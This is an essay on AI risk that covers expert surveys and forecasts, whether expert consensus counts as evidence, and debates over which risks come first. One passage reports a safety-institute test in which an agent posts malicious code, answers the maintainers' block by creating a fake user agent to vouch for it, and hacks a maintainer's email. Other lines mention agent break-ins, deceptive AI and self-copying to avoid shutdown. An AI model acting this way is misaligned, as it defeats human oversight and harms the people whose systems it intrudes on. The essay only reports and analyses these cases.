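The comments on misalignment suggest one reason for the split. Some experts doubted that today's kinds of AI could have goals, while others pointed out that researchers had already demonstrated deceptive behaviour in AI systems and that hardly anyone was using suitable controls.

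Opinions were just as scattered when the team asked all 272 experts to choose up to three of the 24 risks that concerned them most. This was the only question in which every expert considered all the risks. The most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, was picked by 26.8% of the experts, little more than twice the roughly 12.5% that each risk would have got if everyone had picked three at random. Next came power centralisation (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), and dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality (21.6% each). The top choices again included both social and extreme risks.

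These choices did not always match the severity ratings. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among the experts' concerns but twentieth for severity. An expert might reasonably worry about a harm that is already widespread without expecting it to become catastrophic.

### What a panel of forecasters expects

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel of the same name. The panel included 339 experts, such as computer scientists and economists, 60 superforecasters (people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments), and about 1,400 members of the American public.

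In the panel's ninth survey, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, respondents estimated the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among members of the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). Forecasters most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an error that AI introduced into critical infrastructure.

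Their estimates were far lower for an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive, over 800 million, die within five years. These are the median expert's answers:

| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI remains a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

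The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that, with no scenario specified, the experts' figures were 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. So a single expert could consider a serious AI disaster more likely than not by mid-century and a civilisation-wrecking one very unlikely.

Rapid progress made the catastrophe five times as likely by 2050 and about twelve times as likely by 2030. Optimists and pessimists both reasoned that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would push governments to act before a larger one could kill so many people.

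### Comparing the thresholds

The main studies asked about events of very different sizes, with different deadlines. The oldest in the table below is a 2022 tournament with 169 forecasters, which Hadshar helped write up. Its threshold was the death of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period.

| Study | When people answered | What counts | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting tournament | 2022 | More than 10% of people die | 2030 | 0.01–0.35% |
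| AI Impacts | 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent loss of human power | None | Median 5% |
| Saeri and colleagues | Late 2025 | Over 1 million deaths, $100 billion or comparable harm, from one kind of risk | 2030 | Average up to 21.5% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, major harm event | Mid-2026 | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion | 2050 | Median 62% (experts) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, catastrophe | Mid-2026 | More than 10% of people die | 2030 | Median 0.3% (experts) |

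The fairest comparison is between the Delphi study and the panel's question about a major harm event, but it depends on how one reads the institute's statement that experts and superforecasters gave "a one-in-four chance of such an event happening by 2031". In the preceding sentence, the institute reports a 50% chance that such an event will happen by 2035 *if* it ever happens. The institute doesn't make clear whether the one-in-four chance is also conditional.

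The 25% figure for 2031 is probably conditional. If it weren't, the experts' overall estimate would be 25% by 2031 but only about 31%, half of 62%, by 2035. The danger would rise quickly for five years and then almost stop growing, although AI would presumably still be improving. If the figure is conditional, the overall chance by 2031 is about a quarter of 62%, or 16%.

The experts in the Delphi study gave each of two risks an average probability of about 21%, over a slightly shorter period. Their estimates were higher, even for an event with 20,000 times as many deaths. The two sets of estimates seem to contradict each other, or at least to come from groups with very different levels of alarm.

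But some of the Delphi study's criteria are no harder to meet. The financial threshold is the same $100 billion, the losses could add up over five years, and a collapse of privacy or democracy would also count. Saeri and colleagues also report averages, while the institute reports medians. For answers as lopsided as those in the Delphi study, medians would probably be lower. If the one in four turned out to be unconditional, the Delphi figure for any single risk would be a little below the panel's figure for AI as a whole.

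Some real disagreement probably remains. Under rapid AI progress, the median expert on the institute's panel saw about a 25% chance that two of the eight largest democracies among the top economies would become authoritarian by 2040. That outcome is much milder than "global democratic collapse" and has ten more years to happen, yet the Delphi experts gave power centralisation an 18% chance of catastrophe by 2030. Either many of them were thinking of financial losses or some other harm, or they were much more pessimistic than the panel. Both groups would have to answer the same question to settle which explanation is right.

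Both groups also answered before the news in July 2026 that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Their estimates may be different now.

### Why weeks of debate changed so few minds

In April and May 2023, Josh Rosenberg and colleagues tested whether people who disagree this much move closer together once they hear each other's reasons. They recruited 11 people who were worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, all of them specialists, and 11 who were sceptical, nine of them superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes the project.

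Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said that something other than the arguments had changed their figures.

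Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result. Both groups also expected powerful AI, giving about a 90% chance that it would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100.

The researchers also asked the participants to look for cruxes, meaning questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about the risk by 2100. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down, but the researchers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups, or roughly one percentage point. The groups also tended to want different evidence. The worried group cared most about progress in alignment research, and the sceptics about lethal technologies and demonstrations of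 AI seeking power.

Much of the disagreement was about speed. When the researchers asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the worried group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer, with the sceptics giving a 30% chance and the worried group a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. So someone with a 0.12% estimate for this century may still consider AI a serious danger to humanity.

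The two groups disagreed because they started from different assumptions. The sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The worried group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. It is hard to see what evidence could show which starting point is better before it is too late to matter. The sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would shift their views, and the break-in at Hugging Face is closer to one than anything they could have seen in 2023.

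One way to choose between the groups is to compare the accuracy of their past forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated the previous 18 months of AI progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it too, but by less. This is a reason to give the superforecasters' low estimates less weight than their general record would suggest, especially as the institute's panel thought that rapid progress made a catastrophe much more likely. But predicting AI's capabilities is a different skill from predicting how much harm it will cause. Saeri and colleagues cite research showing that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do, but nobody yet has a record of accurate forecasts of AI catastrophes.

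## How much does the agreement prove, given who took part?

Agreement among experts is strong evidence when they reached it in different ways, from different data and with different interests. The agreement on AI risks only partly meets this standard. Few people appear on more than one of the main lists of names, and the groups are more varied than critics often suggest. But most of their members rely on the same small set of studies and company reports, so hundreds of experts may provide only a handful of independent opinions.

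### When agreement counts as evidence

Someone who can't judge the evidence on AI risks might believe the experts because they agree with each other. The philosopher Boaz Miller argues in *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013) that this is reasonable only if the best explanation of their agreement is that they know something. Other common explanations are that the experts were lucky, share a bias, or had practical reasons to present a united front.

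Miller's example of a united front is a 1956 report on atomic radiation that leading geneticists wrote for the US National Academy of Sciences. The geneticists disagreed strongly about which doses were safe but hid this from readers. They feared that physicists would otherwise take over the subject, and they thought the public could not cope with scientific uncertainty. Both AI panels do much better, because they publish at least their main disagreements.

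A varied group can also be wrong together. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, medical scientists agreed that excess stomach acid caused ulcers. An influential paper seemed to have refuted the rival theory that bacteria caused them, physiologists thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to survive, and drug companies earned more from patients who took antacids for years than from a single course of antibiotics. These reasons were largely unrelated, but they all supported the same wrong answer. In 1984 Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacteria to challenge the consensus, and he later shared a Nobel Prize for the work.

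Something similar could happen with AI. A company may like the idea that its product is powerful enough to be dangerous, a safety researcher may need grants, and a government may want more control over technology. All three could endorse the same warning without good evidence for it.

To rule out such explanations, Miller sets three conditions:

1. **Shared standards.** The experts mean the same thing by their main terms and accept the same kinds of evidence.
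2. **Several lines of evidence.** Different methods seem to support the same conclusion, and nobody has ignored or suppressed evidence against it.
3. **Social diversity.** The people who agree differ in background, interests and sources of money.

A consensus can meet each condition more or less fully, and it does not have to be unanimous. If 100 experts each have a 95% chance of accepting a claim, independently of one another, the chance that all 100 accept it is only 0.6%, but the chance that at least 90 do is about 99%. A claim may be true even if the consensus on it meets none of the three conditions, but the agreement then adds nothing to the evidence the experts already had.

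### Testing the AI case

The AI texts do worst on shared standards. Miller describes a 1994 UN conference in Cairo where countries agreed on population policy using terms such as "reproductive rights", which each could interpret in its own way. "Systemic risk" and "catastrophe" are similarly open to interpretation in the AI texts. The institutions also accept different kinds of evidence. The US standards agency NIST excluded speculative risks, while both international panels consider arguments about future systems.

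The Delphi study of 272 experts seems to have only partly avoided this problem, even though everyone received the same definitions and the same scale of harm. In the comments that Saeri and colleagues published, one expert rating the category of dangerous capabilities counted drone warfare between Russia and Ukraine, estimated that AI had added between 1,000 and 100,000 casualties, and concluded that the harm was already "severe". Another expert, whose score went into the same average, wrote about novices getting help with weapons, automated persuasion and the spread of open models. The averages for AI's lack of transparency included a score from someone who blamed it for the Boeing crashes, although the flight-control software involved was not AI in the sense that the other experts were discussing.

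When experts interpret a theory differently, Miller limits the consensus to what they all accept. Physicists disagree about what quantum mechanics means, for example, but they use the same equations, so their consensus covers the equations. By that standard, experts on loss of control have a consensus that AI agents sometimes disobey instructions, but not on whether this will lead to a catastrophe.

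The entries on the list differ more on the second condition. For sexual deepfakes, researchers have surveyed victims and a charity has counted images. For cyberattacks, there are documented intrusions as well as tests of what AI agents can do. These methods have different weaknesses, so they are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. The case that a catastrophic loss of control is a risk still depends on an argument about systems that don't exist yet. Researchers have found several kinds of evidence for the first steps of that argument, but they cannot test the last step directly.

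How well the texts meet the third condition depends on who wrote them. The UN panel is the most diverse group. The United Nations report describes it as gender-balanced, with members from all five UN regional groups. Eight of its 40 members come from African countries. The experts in the Delphi study were 68% male, and 79% came from Europe or North America. The advisers whom governments nominated for the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* came from every inhabited continent, but nearly all of the 31 writers who gave an affiliation worked in Europe or North America. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation, is a clear exception.

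The diversity of the panels' members may have affected what they covered. The UN panel's members wrote about neglected languages, child safety and the mining of materials for hardware. Bengio and colleagues left most such subjects out of the 2026 report, but they had deliberately narrowed its scope, so the difference in membership is only one possible explanation.

### What 272 opinions are worth

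Averaging many people's estimates works because some guess too high and others too low, so their mistakes tend to cancel out. If they all make the same mistake, perhaps because they have read the same flawed study, averaging doesn't remove it.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed how to count opinions when errors are related. If *n* experts are equally accurate and the correlation between the errors of any two is *r*, they are worth as much as this number of independent experts:

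*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

The formula follows from the variance of an average, which measures how far the average tends to fall from the truth. If one expert's error has variance V, the average of *m* experts with independent errors has variance V/*m*, and the average of *n* experts with correlated errors has variance V(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. Setting the two variances equal and solving for *m* gives the formula.

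With a correlation of 0.1, 272 experts are equivalent to about 10 independent ones, since 272 / (1 + 271 × 0.1) = 272 / 28.1 ≈ 10. The 0.1 is only an illustration, and means that a tenth of the variance in each expert's error comes from something they all share, such as a common source or the mood of the field. If each expert is typically wrong by 10 percentage points, the average of all 272 would be wrong by about 0.6 points if their errors were independent, and by about 3.2 points with a correlation of 0.1.

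The table compares a group the size of the UN panel with one the size of the Delphi study.

| Correlation between errors | 40 experts are worth | 272 experts are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 272 |
| 0.01 | 29 | 73 |
| 0.1 | 8.2 | 9.7 |
| 0.3 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

If the correlation between experts is 0.1, no number of them can be worth more than 10 independent experts, and 40 are already worth about 8. *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (Morrison and Schmittlein, 1991) describes it as a surprising result that one more correlated expert usually adds very little. So it hardly matters for this purpose that only 34 to 163 people rated each risk in the Delphi study, because at the same correlation 34 experts are worth 7.9 independent ones and 163 are worth 9.5.

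Nobody knows how strongly experts' errors about AI risks are correlated. To measure this, researchers would need many forecasts of AI disasters and a record of which ones happened. Evidence from other fields suggests that experts' judgements are often similar. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) reports an average correlation of 0.60 between staff at *Time* magazine who forecast its advertising sales, and correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. These figures can't go straight into the formula because they describe the experts' judgements, not their errors, and two good doctors will agree about most patients because both are right.

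The assumption of equal correlations is also unrealistic. Two machine-learning researchers from the same laboratory probably share more errors than either shares with a labour economist in Nairobi. Broomell and Budescu describe an earlier analysis by Hogarth, who found that adding an expert who thinks differently can be better than adding one with a slightly better record. Organisers who want a more reliable average should therefore look outside the existing circle first.

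The Delphi method may itself raise the correlation, since the experts saw one another's answers between rounds. One expert changed a rating of how vulnerable schools are from "minimally" to "highly" after reading the others' comments, while another read the comments on AI welfare and kept the original rating. The expert who changed the rating gave reasons, including the sensitivity of pupils' records and how unevenly schools manage their computer systems. Miller argues that discussion makes people's opinions less independent but can still make a conclusion more reliable, because people can point out one another's mistakes.

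Surveying 272 AI risk specialists reveals more about what such specialists believe than surveying 40 would. But the confidence intervals around their average answers show roughly what similar experts would say, and don't measure how likely a catastrophe is.

### The same names on different lists

Yoshua Bengio appears more often than anyone else in the history of the shared list. The Future of Life Institute consulted him on the pause letter, he signed the extinction statement, and he led the 2023 paper *Managing extreme AI risks*. He chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, co-chairs the UN panel and has briefed the Security Council. Because his opinion is part of all six, they are not separate confirmations of the list.

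The table compares four published lists of names: the 2023 paper's 25 authors, the UN panel's 40 members, the Delphi study's 188 authors, and 60 people named in the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* (the chair, his two advisers, the 33 writers and the 24 senior advisers). Many of the Delphi authors took part in the study as experts.

| Lists compared | Number on both | Names |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 paper and Safety Report | 6 | Bengio, Hinton, Mindermann, Russell, Yao, Zhang |
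| Safety Report and Delphi study | 6 | Bucknall, Casper, Murray, Newman, Ng, Paskov |
| Safety Report and UN panel | 3 | Bengio, Ludermir, Schölkopf |
| 2023 paper and UN panel | 1 | Bengio |
| UN panel and Delphi study | 1 | Korolova |
| 2023 paper and Delphi study | 0 | None |

Of the 297 different people on these lists, 15 (about 5%) appear more than once. The true overlap is somewhat larger, because some Delphi participants chose to remain anonymous and three of the authors also reviewed the Safety Report informally. Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist on the UN panel, was also India's nominee on the advisory panel for the first *International AI Safety Report*.

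Five per cent is a low overlap for people who work on the same subject, but the overlap is greatest among those with the most influence. Bengio has the final say over one panel's text and jointly leads the other. The Safety Report's secretariat, which supports the writers, has 14 people. Five work at Mila, the Quebec research institute Bengio is affiliated with, and nine work for the British government's AI Security Institute.

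Some overlap is normal in a young field. Few people have studied how AI agents behave when someone tries to shut them down, and a panel that excluded everyone who had already advised another would lose much of its expertise. The people who appear repeatedly are also not all alarmed about AI. The Safety Report's writers and advisers include Kapoor and Narayanan, who reject much of the usual argument about superintelligence, and the economist Daron Acemoglu, who has forecast only modest productivity gains from AI.

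Shared sources are probably a bigger problem than shared members. The UN panel's 40 members come from 37 countries, but they mostly have to rely on the same tests and company reports as everyone else to learn what frontier models can do. According to the United Nations report, the United States has 75% of the computing power among the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%. The panel adds that most countries lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. If a company makes a mistake in a safety test, researchers in Burkina Faso and California will both start from the same wrong result, though they may interpret it differently.

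### Money, companies and missing voices

Miller illustrates the danger of shared funding with an imaginary case. Many studies, using different methods, all find that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer. Their results look convincing until we learn that tobacco companies helped pay for every one of them. The findings might still be true, but the funding is now a better explanation for why the studies agree.

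The AI texts have no single funder of this kind. The British government's institute helps run the Safety Report. The UN panel's donors are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, part of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's philanthropy. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the Delphi study. Saeri and colleagues state that the bank reviewed the study's design but did not influence the data or the conclusions, although two of its employees are co-authors. A bank has no obvious reason to exaggerate the danger of AI that pursues its own goals.

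Philanthropic money could matter more by influencing which questions get asked, since the choice of questions can affect the results even if nobody changes the answers. The Future of Life Institute helped to pay for the 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, wrote the 2023 pause letter and organised the 2025 statement on superintelligence, so one charity with a definite view of the future contributed to three of the main texts. The institute doesn't seem to have dictated the content of the 2018 report, which largely set aside loss of control, one of the institute's chief concerns. O'Donovan and colleagues make a related complaint about the AI Impacts survey of researchers, whose organisers focus on existential risk.

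Critics of the AI companies have more evidence for their view. Tucker and colleagues accused the UN panel of presenting a company's security failure as a story about uncontrollable machines. Gebru and colleagues, who criticized the pause letter, wanted people to focus on what companies were already doing to workers and artists. Both groups think talk of future dangers can distract from companies' present responsibilities.

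Company staff help produce the consensus. The 18 organisations that reviewed the Safety Report for industry include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and a Google DeepMind executive, Joëlle Barral, sits on the UN panel. The chief executives of three leading developers signed the extinction statement. The companies' safety frameworks also fit the critics' account, because they cover weapons and cyberattacks but leave bias, privacy and job loss to other policies.

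There are limits to how much this proves. Reviewers can comment on the Safety Report but cannot decide what it says, and they also included 30 civil society organisations and many academics. Members of the UN panel must promise not to take instructions from any government or other source, and the staff who help them with drafting are accountable to the panel on matters of substance. Only nine of the 272 Delphi participants said they worked for a frontier AI company.

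The companies also have reasons not to exaggerate the risks. A warning that AI could end humanity may impress investors, but it also gives governments a reason to regulate. Saeri and colleagues argue that competition tempts developers to lobby for weaker rules. The experts in the Delphi study gave the companies most of the responsibility for dealing with the risks, which suggests that the companies didn't control the study.

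Self-selection is a more serious weakness of that study. Saeri and colleagues built their invitation list from conference attendees, authors and professional referrals, then asked participants to suggest colleagues. Another 40% of the participants came through looser channels, including a public sign-up form. People tend to recommend colleagues they respect, who often see the problem as they do. Saeri and colleagues also warn that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than other experts. If so, the study's average estimates are higher than experts in general would give, and recruiting a larger sample in the same way would not correct this.

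Saeri and colleagues also concede that their sample does not represent every region. The 21% from outside Europe and North America were about 57 people, and fewer would have rated any one risk, because experts rated only the risks they knew about. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether specialists in Latin America, for instance, would rank the risks differently. The UN panel represents the world's regions much better, though 40 appointed scientists can't represent the workers and patients whom AI affects most.

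### Agreement across borders

One reply to the critics is that Chinese and Western experts have drawn up similar lists despite having different incentives. A Chinese standards official has no reason to help American companies raise money, yet China's official framework includes loss of control and weapons as well as discrimination and job loss. That makes it harder to dismiss the shared list as a product of Silicon Valley's interests.

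This is good evidence, but the two sides have not worked separately. The Chinese computer scientists Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang co-wrote the 2023 paper with Bengio and Hinton and advised on the 2026 Safety Report. Ng wrote for that report and took part in the Delphi study with two colleagues from Concordia AI. Chinese and Western scientists have also met regularly at the International Dialogues on AI Safety. They may have persuaded one another with good arguments, but because of this contact, Chinese agreement is not a fully independent check on Western opinion.

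The official lists are also less alike than they appear. China's framework and NIST's guide overlap only slightly more than two random lists of the same lengths would. The case for convergence is stronger for the scientists who met and wrote together than for the two governments' documents, but the scientists are also less independent of one another.

The more persuasive reply is that the evidence for several entries doesn't depend on the panels. The Internet Watch Foundation assessed thousands of AI-made child abuse images as part of its ordinary work. Firefox's developers could check for themselves whether the security flaws an AI model found were real. A person who distrusted every member of both panels could still accept those findings. There is no comparable record to show whether AI might permanently escape human control, so readers have to judge the experts' arguments.

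## Why do experts who accept the same list disagree about what comes first?

People who accept the same list of AI risks can still rank them differently because they disagree about how fast AI will change the world and how to weigh a certain harm against an unlikely but vast one. Some put extreme risks first, while others start with present harms. Some think the two are too closely connected to rank, and others want governments to start with society's ability to cope with whatever happens.

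### Extreme risks first

Nobody knows how to make sure that an AI smarter than people would do what its developers intend, and companies are racing to build one anyway. Bengio made this the centre of his case in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024). Without claiming that disaster is certain, he argues that so much is at stake that people who see nothing to worry about should have very strong evidence. He also points out that laws, regulators and treaties take years or decades to set up, so waiting for proof is risky.

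Bengio thinks simply telling an AI to behave may not work. Suppose a developer gives a system a goal and a safety rule written in ordinary language. If the system can't easily reach the goal within the rule, it may find a reading of the rule that technically allows what the developer meant to forbid, much as corporate lawyers do with the law. Governments usually close legal loopholes after companies find them, but they may not get many attempts with a superintelligence.

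Paul Christiano gave a more urgent warning in November 2026. If development continues as fast as possible, he considers an AI takeover within three years "something like a coin flip", as Wells reported. By a takeover he meant that AI systems would "call the shots" on Earth, and that anyone trying to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), that without a slowdown there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year.

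Christiano is especially worried that companies are automating their own research while their security is still weak. If a company built a very powerful system and held it back for safety reasons, someone might steal it. So he wants companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets.

Field also described a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, to complete a challenge. When human maintainers blocked it, he said, the agent created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user and vouched for the request. The first agent also hacked a maintainer's email.

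This falls well short of a takeover, as did the summer's break-ins. The "coin flip" is Christiano's own judgement. Bengio concedes that nobody has a quantitative model of these risks, but he thinks informed judgement deserves some weight when nothing better exists.

### Present harms first

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender, who both criticized the 2023 pause letter, want governments to start with harms that are already happening. Gebru argues that companies are selling "faulty, unreliable systems" while marketing them as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent". She told Democracy Now!, in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), that technology leaders are lobbying to regulate themselves so that nobody can hold them liable under existing laws. She calls this regulatory capture, meaning that an industry controls the rules it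 is supposed to obey.

Her description of the problem affects the choice of remedy. If AI is an ordinary product with defects, courts and consumer agencies already know roughly how to handle it. If it is something like a new species, governments may feel they need special rules and may ask the companies to help write them.

In *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026), Gebru also objects to the environmental toll of data centres, which she thinks are not really necessary. In November 2026, as Anthropic's shares began trading, Bender warned that hype was steering regulators towards hypothetical risks while workers, communities and public services were already facing concrete harms (The Seattle Focal, *UW's Emily Bender*, 2026). Lennard (2026) added in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that people also overlook military uses of AI while executives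 get rich.

This position has a practical advantage. A regulator who orders a company to fix a faulty hiring system can check a year later whether the system makes fewer errors, but nobody can check in the same way whether a policy has made extinction less likely.

The argument that AI warnings are hype is weakest where it infers from a company's motive that a warning is false, since a company may profit from a correct warning. Phillips (2026) makes this objection in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, writing from the political left, where many people dismiss such warnings as exaggeration that benefits large technology companies. Futrelle (2026) also wrote for a left-wing magazine, and in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* urged readers to be afraid and "regulate aggressively".

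Talk of extinction can also lead to stricter rules for companies. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans for a bill that would permanently ban developing superintelligence and pause advanced AI research until the United States had a strict safety regime.

Bengio shares much of the critics' distrust of companies. He compares AI developers to fossil fuel firms and to the makers of thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects. But he doubts existing laws are enough.

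### One connected problem

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. One is decisive, such as a sudden takeover. The other is accumulative, where many smaller harms gradually weaken a society until a shock it would once have survived brings it down. For example, years of deepfakes might teach people to ignore official warnings, and job losses might leave a government short of money and support. A cyberattack on the power grid could then do far more damage than it would have ten years earlier.

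If this is right, reducing disinformation also helps prevent catastrophe, and it makes little sense to ask which should come first. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini makes a simpler version of this argument in *Machines of ruthless efficiency*. He describes the most extreme risks as "just another point on the same spectrum" and wants the two groups of worried people to stop fighting each other.

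Social harms and extreme risks can also have the same causes. A company racing its competitors has less time to test a model for bias or dangerous abilities. Both sides also worry about concentrated power. Bengio told the Security Council that it was one of three global threats, and Duran's interview with Gebru is partly about technology billionaires trying to consolidate power. Bengio also told the Council that the race is the product of choices and "not a law of nature", which Gebru and Bender could easily endorse.

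The accumulative argument is hard to test, because societies absorb many harms without collapsing. It would be stronger if researchers found, for instance, that places with more AI-made disinformation coped worse with floods or epidemics. It is also little help to a government deciding how to spend a limited budget, since almost any harm might contribute to a future collapse. And harms with the same cause sometimes need different remedies. A law against racing might help with both kinds of harm, but a better hiring algorithm wouldn't stop someone from stealing a powerful model.

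### Resilience first

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to transform society, but only as fast as people and organisations can adapt. AI may well find promising drugs faster, but clinical trials will still take years. They criticise both people who expect superintelligence to remove such obstacles and people who treat the obstacles as fixed. They would rather ask how regulators could test drugs faster without losing safety. They cite resistance to self-driving cars as a case where protecting the status quo can do harm, since they consider the cars safer than human drivers.

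Kapoor and colleagues also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so defences that rely on training models to behave well, or on keeping them away from dangerous people, will sometimes fail. They want a "broad portfolio of defenses" centred on resilience. This could mean hospitals that can keep working without their computers and power companies that can repair their systems quickly. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) argues that operators of US critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than they can protect against its risks.

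People can support these measures without agreeing on how likely any of the risks are. A hospital with good backups is safer whether the attacker is a criminal, a foreign state or an escaped AI agent, and also when software fails without an attack.

Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected defence, but that is less clear now that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience in the age of AI" (Woollaston, 2026, *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*). The commitment still has to be turned into working defences, and because its heading is so broad, the money may not reach hospitals and power companies.

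A more serious problem is that resilience only helps if people can still recover. In a takeover as Christiano defines it, they could no longer correct what had gone wrong.

### Speed, added danger and reversibility

Christiano and Kapoor's group disagree most about speed, and much of this disagreement is about whether AI can do research by itself. Kapoor's group gave agents open-ended research tasks, and expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the resulting papers. The group thinks most tests of AI research ability are misleading because the answers are easy to check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, replies that progress has been faster than even the people who predicted fast progress expected.

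Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests with newer models. They will have good reason to move towards Christiano's view if reviewers begin to accept the papers, and he will have reason to move towards theirs if several more generations of models fail.

They also differ on whether a dangerous AI would have to wait for institutions. Patients, doctors and regulators can slow down a new drug because it needs their cooperation. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so without asking for anyone's cooperation. Christiano argues that even an AI trained entirely inside a data centre could be too capable for people to control. So slow adoption by hospitals and firms is good evidence that AI will change medicine and jobs slowly, but much weaker evidence that a takeover would be slow. A sceptic can answer that AI systems would still need electricity, chips and repairs, all of which people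 control.

Waiting to see who is right will help less than one might hope. Suppose someone gives 50% credence each to Christiano's one-in-three forecast of superintelligence within a year and a sceptic's forecast of 1%. If companies go at full speed for a year and superintelligence doesn't arrive, her credence in Christiano's forecast should fall only to about 40%. If it does arrive, her credence should rise to 97%, but by then it may be too late to act on it. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) shares this worry about timing in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*. He puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%.

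Experts also disagree about how much AI adds to existing dangers. Researchers have tried to measure this for biological weapons in the uplift studies, but the results have not settled the question. A larger study with more realistic tasks could change minds on either side.

Critics less often ask the same question about social harms, but they should. If human caseworkers wrongly refuse 6% of benefit claims and an AI system wrongly refuses 8%, the system adds 20,000 wrongful refusals per million claims. If it wrongly refuses 4%, it reduces the harm, although the people it wrongly refuses may find it harder to appeal. Researchers could settle many such cases by comparing AI systems with the people they replace. Loss of control is different because the danger wouldn't exist without AI.

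Bengio and Christiano put extreme risks first mainly because the harm could not be reversed. A government can repeal a bad law or compensate a worker, but nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded copies of it. Present harms can also be permanent for the people who suffer them, some of whom die, but society survives and can learn from the mistake, which it might not be able to do after an extreme harm.

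To test whether an AI agent that copies itself can be shut down, engineers could release a harmless one on a closed network and try to find and delete every copy. Repeated success would weaken the case for putting loss of control first, at least for agents of that ability. If copies survived for weeks, people who rely on shutting systems down would have to reconsider.

### Small chances, and whose harms count

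The remaining disagreements are partly about values. People differ on how much weight to give a small chance of a vast harm and on whose harms should count most, and these choices change how they rank the risks.

Suppose that over the next ten years, a faulty AI system for sorting patients is certain to kill 10,000 of the one million poor patients who depend on the clinics that use it. There is also a 1% chance that an AI catastrophe will kill 100 million of the world's 8 billion people at random.

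| Ranked by | Faulty clinic system | Catastrophe | Which comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | Catastrophe |
| Worst case | 10,000 | 100,000,000 | Catastrophe |
| Risk to each of the clinics' patients | 1% | 0.0125% | Clinic system |

A risk's expected deaths are its probability multiplied by the number of people it would kill. By this measure, the catastrophe comes first by a factor of 100, and it stays first unless its probability is below 0.01%. The median sceptic in the 2023 experiment on AI disagreements put the chance of existential catastrophe this century at 0.12%, so even some sceptics' estimates may be high enough to put an extreme risk first.

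Experts also dispute the probability itself. Bengio suggested in 2023 that when people don't know the right probability, they should average over a range of values, perhaps from a poll of experts. Suppose nine out of ten experts put the chance of the catastrophe at 0.001% and the tenth puts it at 10%. The average is almost exactly 1%, almost all of it due to the tenth expert, and that is high enough to put the catastrophe first. Yet each of the other nine expects only 1,000 deaths from it and would rank the clinics first.

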